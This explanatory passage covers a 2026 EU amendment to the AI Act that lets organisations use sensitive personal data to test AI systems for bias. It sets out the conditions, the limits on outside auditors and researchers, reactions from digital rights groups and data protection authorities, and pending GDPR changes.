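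The EU made it easier in July 2026 to use such data to test for bias. Its AI Act had already allowed this for companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to those that develop or use other AI systems. A social network could therefore rely on it to audit its recommendation software. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), imposes several conditions:

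- The data must be strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to illegal discrimination.
- Other data, including anonymous or artificial data, must be inadequate for the purpose.
- The organisation must protect the data, restrict access to it and record why it was needed.
- No other party may receive or access the data.
- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the storage period ends.

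The ban on access by others could complicate audits like Airbnb's, in which an outside partner holds the labels. The amendment also does not require anyone to look for bias. It gives no new permission to independent researchers who neither develop nor use the system, so they still need a justification under the GDPR.

Digital rights groups are unhappy with the change. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists the rules on special-category data among the safeguards that the amendment weakens or complicates. The EU's data protection authorities had been less opposed and recommended in January 2026 that the strict necessity requirement be kept, according to the National Law Review, and the final text keeps it.

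The AI Act bans some software that infers race or religion, but only if it uses biometric data such as faces. Names are not biometric data, so the ban does not cover a program that guesses caste from them.

The GDPR may also change. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on a set of amendments. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing rules continue to apply.
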